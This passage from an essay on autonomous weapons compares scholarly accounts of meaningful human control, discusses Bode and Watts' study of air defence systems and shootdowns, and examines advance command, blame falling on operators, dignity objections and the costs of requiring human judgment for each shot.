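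Neither condition requires a veto. If a friendly fighter matches a system's rule and the system shoots at it, the system has failed the tracking condition, because the people who wrote the rule wanted to stop missiles. A weapon that aborts by itself when a child appears may track human reasons better than one that relies on a distracted operator. But it is hard to find out whether a system will respond to the right reasons in situations that nobody has tested.

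Merel Ekelhof, a lawyer, looks for human control in the whole military targeting process. A pilot who bombs coordinates through cloud may know very little about the target, but intelligence analysts, lawyers and commanders may have studied it for days. Judging human control by what the pilot can see would therefore be misleading. This account describes planned strikes well, but it fits less well when a system finds its own targets within minutes, because the analysts and lawyers have not examined the particular target.

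Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher, think that no single level of control suits every weapon. They propose that, by default, a person should choose each target. States could agree on exceptions, depending on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how predictably it behaves. A power to veto might be enough for a weapon that only defends against objects, but the ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm would be a reason for stricter control. A government that wanted an exception would have to argue for it, and the default would apply unless states agreed.

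The table applies these accounts to two default-on weapons. The verdicts are interpretations, because the authors did not assess these exact cases.

| Account | Ship's gun firing at missiles on the open sea | Rocket launcher firing at enemy artillery near a town |
|---|---|---|
| Sharkey | Possibly acceptable, if someone is monitoring it | Not acceptable |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Acceptable with good information, testing and training | Acceptable only if someone knows who is near the target |
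| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Acceptable if the rule reliably separates missiles from aircraft | Probably not, because the system cannot respond to civilians it does not detect |
| Ekelhof | Depends on the preparation and the limits on use | Depends on how recently people checked the target |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Acceptable if states have agreed on an exception | Not acceptable |

Definitions of meaningful human control have more in common than the disagreements between them suggest. Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on work by Ekelhof and by Eklund, list four elements that recur. Operators need training and clear information, the system must behave predictably, someone must be accountable for it throughout its life, and operators must have an effective way to intervene, with enough time to understand the information and decide. A system that gives operators very little time to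 veto lacks the last element, even if it meets the other three.

### What Bode and Watts found

Bode and Watts wanted to know what human control consists of in weapons that militaries already use. They catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are close-in systems, eleven defend a wider area and six are designed to stop ballistic missiles. The entries describe each system's automated functions and how upgrades changed them. They also give the system's response time and the number of targets it can handle at once, as rough indicators of the demands on operators.

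In automatic mode, several close-in systems can reportedly detect and engage a target in about six seconds. Russia's S-400, which covers a much larger area, reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can deliberate about a target in that time.

They combined the catalogue with a study of five shootdowns: Flights 655, 17 and 752, and the two by Patriot. They concluded that the operator's role is both minimal and "impossibly complex". Operators mostly watch the system, but they have to recognise its rare mistakes without understanding well how it reaches its decisions.

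The operator's role shrank gradually. In the Second World War, naval gunners kept enemy aircraft in their sights by hand, and a new gunsight corrected their aim for the target's movement. Faster aircraft and missiles left less time to react. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with missiles in 1967, navies looked for faster defences, and Phalanx was one result. Later upgrades automated more tasks, but no single upgrade forced governments to decide how small the operator's role should be.

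Bode and Watts argue that this practice has created a norm, a shared understanding of what is appropriate. States have come to treat the reduced role as normal without debating it in public, and this could weaken any future treaty standard. One of their examples is a 1987 US law, which they read as requiring an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defence such as Patriot fires. The law does not define the phrase, and Hawley thought that in practice a "warm body" at the console was almost enough to satisfy it.

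The response times are weaker evidence than they seem, because they show how quickly a system can fire, while the veto window also depends on when it has to fire. A gun that can respond in six seconds may be able to wait twenty if the radar detects the missile early. The catalogue also relies on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that crews may not use every one of a system's automatic functions.

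Bode and Watts chose the five shootdowns because something had gone wrong, so they are a selective sample. People apparently decided to fire in at least three of them, so those cases show how a person can misjudge a track in a highly automated system, rather than how an operator can fail to veto an automatic shot in time.

The claim about a norm is harder to test. States may have accepted a smaller role for operators, or they may have bought faster defences only because missiles became faster. The US reaction to the Patriot accidents also complicates the claim, because commanders restricted automatic fire once the danger was obvious. The study argues more convincingly that the existence of an override is poor evidence of control. It also calls for states to disclose how crews use these systems, which would help to test the claim about a norm.

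Bode and Watts want a treaty to require their three conditions for control, including the capacity to scrutinise each targeting decision. A strict version of this rule would probably prohibit Trophy's automatic response, since nobody can scrutinise a decision that takes half a second. They left vehicle protection systems such as Trophy out of the catalogue and suggested them for later research, so the study doesn't cover the weapons to which its proposal would be hardest to apply.

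### Control exercised before the attack

Defenders of automatic systems reply that people control them in advance, by writing the rules, choosing the mode, and limiting where and when the systems operate. Bode and Watts accept that these measures matter, but consider the operator's control at the moment of use decisive. They point out that the limits on Patriot's use did not prevent it from shooting down friendly aircraft.

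The Army's poor preparation of its Patriot crews shows that earlier control can fail, but control at the last moment can fail too, as it did with the captain of the Gettysburg. The Army's failure is a reason to hold the people responsible for preparing crews to a higher standard.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich offers a useful test of when an earlier decision is enough for control. A commander controls an outcome if some order would produce it in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur without that order. The commander therefore has to know which situations may arise once the weapon is on. If a small, unforeseeable change, such as a bus turning into a street, would completely change the result, switching on the weapon gives the commander little control over whom it hits.

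Suppose a ship is far from any air route, and a harmless aircraft matching its firing rule passes once every 1,000 hours on average, at random times. If the captain uses default-on mode for a four-hour watch, the chance that at least one such aircraft appears is about 0.4%. The captain can predict fairly well what the system will shoot at, and the system keeps checking the object it may hit.

Suppose an artillery system operates near a town, and civilians enter the danger area once every 20 minutes on average. If a drone finds the area empty 10 minutes before the shells land, the chance that someone enters in those 10 minutes is about 39%. Checking one minute before would reduce this to about 5%. Even if the commander chose the mode carefully, the information behind that choice goes out of date within minutes, and a radar that tracks shells cannot update it.

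A ship can also lose its advantage, for example when it escorts a carrier. If the carrier's returning jets match the rule once every 10 hours, the chance of at least one such track during the watch rises to about 33%. An artillery system firing into an empty desert may be as predictable as a lone ship. Earlier control is enough when the situation changes slowly compared with the time since someone last checked it and the system's sensors can detect the differences that matter.

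An early version of the Royal Air Force's Brimstone missile searched for vehicles by itself after launch, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007, the air force issued an urgent requirement to add laser guidance so that a person could select the target. Choosing the search area had apparently not given operators enough control over what the missile would hit.

### From control to command

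Two works develop the idea of earlier control under the name "meaningful human command". Devitt argues that people cannot follow a weapon that acts in milliseconds, and that they lose concentration when a slow one does almost nothing for weeks. Devitt therefore proposes that commanders make their decisions before deployment and record them in an "advance control directive".

The model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would prepare the military version with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would rehearse the mission in simulations, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones until people could follow each decision. The directive would then state:

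- which missions the commander authorises, and under what conditions;
- what risks the commander accepts;
- who is responsible for each function;
- what the weapon must record for a later review.

For a ship, such a directive could authorise automatic fire at low, fast objects in one sector and require the crew to switch it off when friendly jets are returning. Investigators would then have a record of what the commander knew and intended, which they could not get from an operator's inaction. The directive would also make the tracing condition easier to meet, provided that the person who signed it had understood it.

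Devitt acknowledges the weakness of the comparison. Medical directives have existed since the 1970s, but plenty of evidence shows that they often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that patients and doctors did not discuss. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt answers that designers can limit a machine to functions people can plan for, and that the machine will keep to the agreement. But a weapon that follows its instructions can still do harm when the situation has changed.

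The cases also differ morally, because patients mostly accept risks to themselves while commanders impose them on other people. Careful planning can show that a commander acted responsibly, but it can't provide the consent that gives a medical directive much of its authority.

Hepworth and colleagues also titled their 2026 paper *Meaningful Human Command*, but they base the idea on mission command. In this approach, which goes back to the Prussian army, commanders explain what they want to achieve and let subordinates work out how. Hepworth and colleagues would extend it to machines. They argue that requiring direct human control gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful, and that such control fails when an enemy jams the communications link.

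Mission command depends on qualities that machines may lack. In a table of its principles, Hepworth and colleagues mark mutual trust as not applicable to machines, and shared understanding, the commander's intent and disciplined initiative as only partly applicable. Accepting risk is one of the few principles they consider fully suitable. A commander can be confident that a machine will perform as it did in tests, but this is different from trusting a subordinate to notice that an order no longer makes sense.

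Hepworth and colleagues' criticism of meaningful human control applies mainly to their own definition of it, in which an operator directly oversees the system and can intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require this, and neither does Ekelhof. Much of what Hepworth and colleagues call command would count as control under those accounts.

Calling earlier decisions "command" does not make them better informed, so the artillery commander near the town would still need recent information about who was there. Treating these decisions as command is most useful where it adds duties, such as rehearsing failures and recording who accepted which risk.

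### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest operator. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

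A nominal veto makes this kind of blame easier. Investigators can say that the operator should have pressed the stop button, even if the operator had three seconds to decide and the screen showed a missile. Because the weapon fires by default, the operator's only error may have been failing to act. Without a stop button, investigators would have to ask who designed the weapon and who switched it on.

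After Flight 752 was shot down, the Iranian general responsible for the air defence unit said that if there was a mistake, "it was made by one of our members", and Iran's foreign minister also blamed human error. The operator did make a mistake, but other people had left the airspace open and warned the crew to expect cruise missiles. Bode and Watts think that operators at the bottom of the chain of command often take the blame for failures in how organisations design and run these systems.

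Devitt uses the term "cooked apple" for a sane and competent soldier whose reduced role in a complex system has taken away the freedom, knowledge or ability to act well. In Devitt's view, this soldier is not responsible for the decision, unlike a "bad apple" who knowingly breaks the rules.

Some operators of automated weapons still deserve part of the blame. The captain of the Vincennes had about four minutes, and someone on the ship could have checked the airliner's altitude. A crew that ignores clear warnings can't put all the blame on the designers. Judging each person by what they could have known and changed is fairer, and it would often move part of the blame from the operator to the people who wrote the rule, shortened the training or chose the mode.

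Hepworth and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons create no gap in responsibility because a chain of human decisions always leads to their use. Even if it does, blame may not go to the right person in that chain. An organisation can hold the operator responsible because they are the easiest person to identify.

### When the target is a person

Some critics would object to automatic attacks on people even if the override worked perfectly. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that respect for people, including enemies in war, requires us to acknowledge them as persons when we decide to kill them. He thinks that if a machine selects and attacks someone, in an important sense nobody has decided whether that person should live or die.

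This objection is stronger against default-on mode than against approval mode, where a person at least has to decide that the attack should go ahead, even if they do so carelessly. In default-on mode, someone can die because an operator was looking at another screen. A better override would prevent more mistakes, but it would not require anyone to consider the people the system correctly identified as enemies.

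Susanne Burri, also a philosopher, disagrees that such killings are disrespectful. She compares the machine to a lion hunting its prey, which shows no disrespect because it is only doing what lions do. The comparison helps explain why the machine itself has done nothing disrespectful. But nobody sends a lion to hunt, so the comparison is less convincing about the people who built the machine and sent it to kill.

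Ordinary warfare is a harder problem for the argument from dignity. Gun crews routinely kill people they have never seen, and a bomb dropped on a headquarters kills whoever is inside. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim, much of modern war violates it. Sparrow's supporters could reply that in those cases a person has at least decided to attack that place at that time, whereas an autonomous weapon may select a target that nobody knew existed. That difference is real, though it may matter little to the people under fire.

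The dignity objection hardly applies to a gun that shoots at missiles, since a missile has nobody aboard. It applies more strongly to a sentry gun, and somewhat to automatic artillery, because an enemy rocket launcher usually has a crew.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Requiring meaningful control over every shot can also lead to deaths. The Stark's gun was on standby when missiles hit the ship. According to Hawley, the restrictions on firing after the 2003 shootdowns "took Patriot out of the fight". People in a camp under missile attack deserve protection as much as people on a friendly aircraft.

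Suppose a treaty required at least 15 seconds of human judgment for each target. In the earlier example of six slow missiles, one operator has about 60 seconds, enough to judge four. The ship would need a second operator, or it would have to let two missiles through. The single fast missile leaves about 10 seconds, so extra operators would not help, and the ship could not lawfully use that system to defend itself against it.

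This argument supports automatic fire only when an attack is under way and a person could not respond in time. Even then, automatic fire may endanger people other than those it protects. A warship's crew accepted some danger when they joined the navy, but the passengers on an airliner overhead did not. A captain who sets the system to fire unless stopped in order to protect the crew therefore has a particular duty to find out who else is flying nearby.
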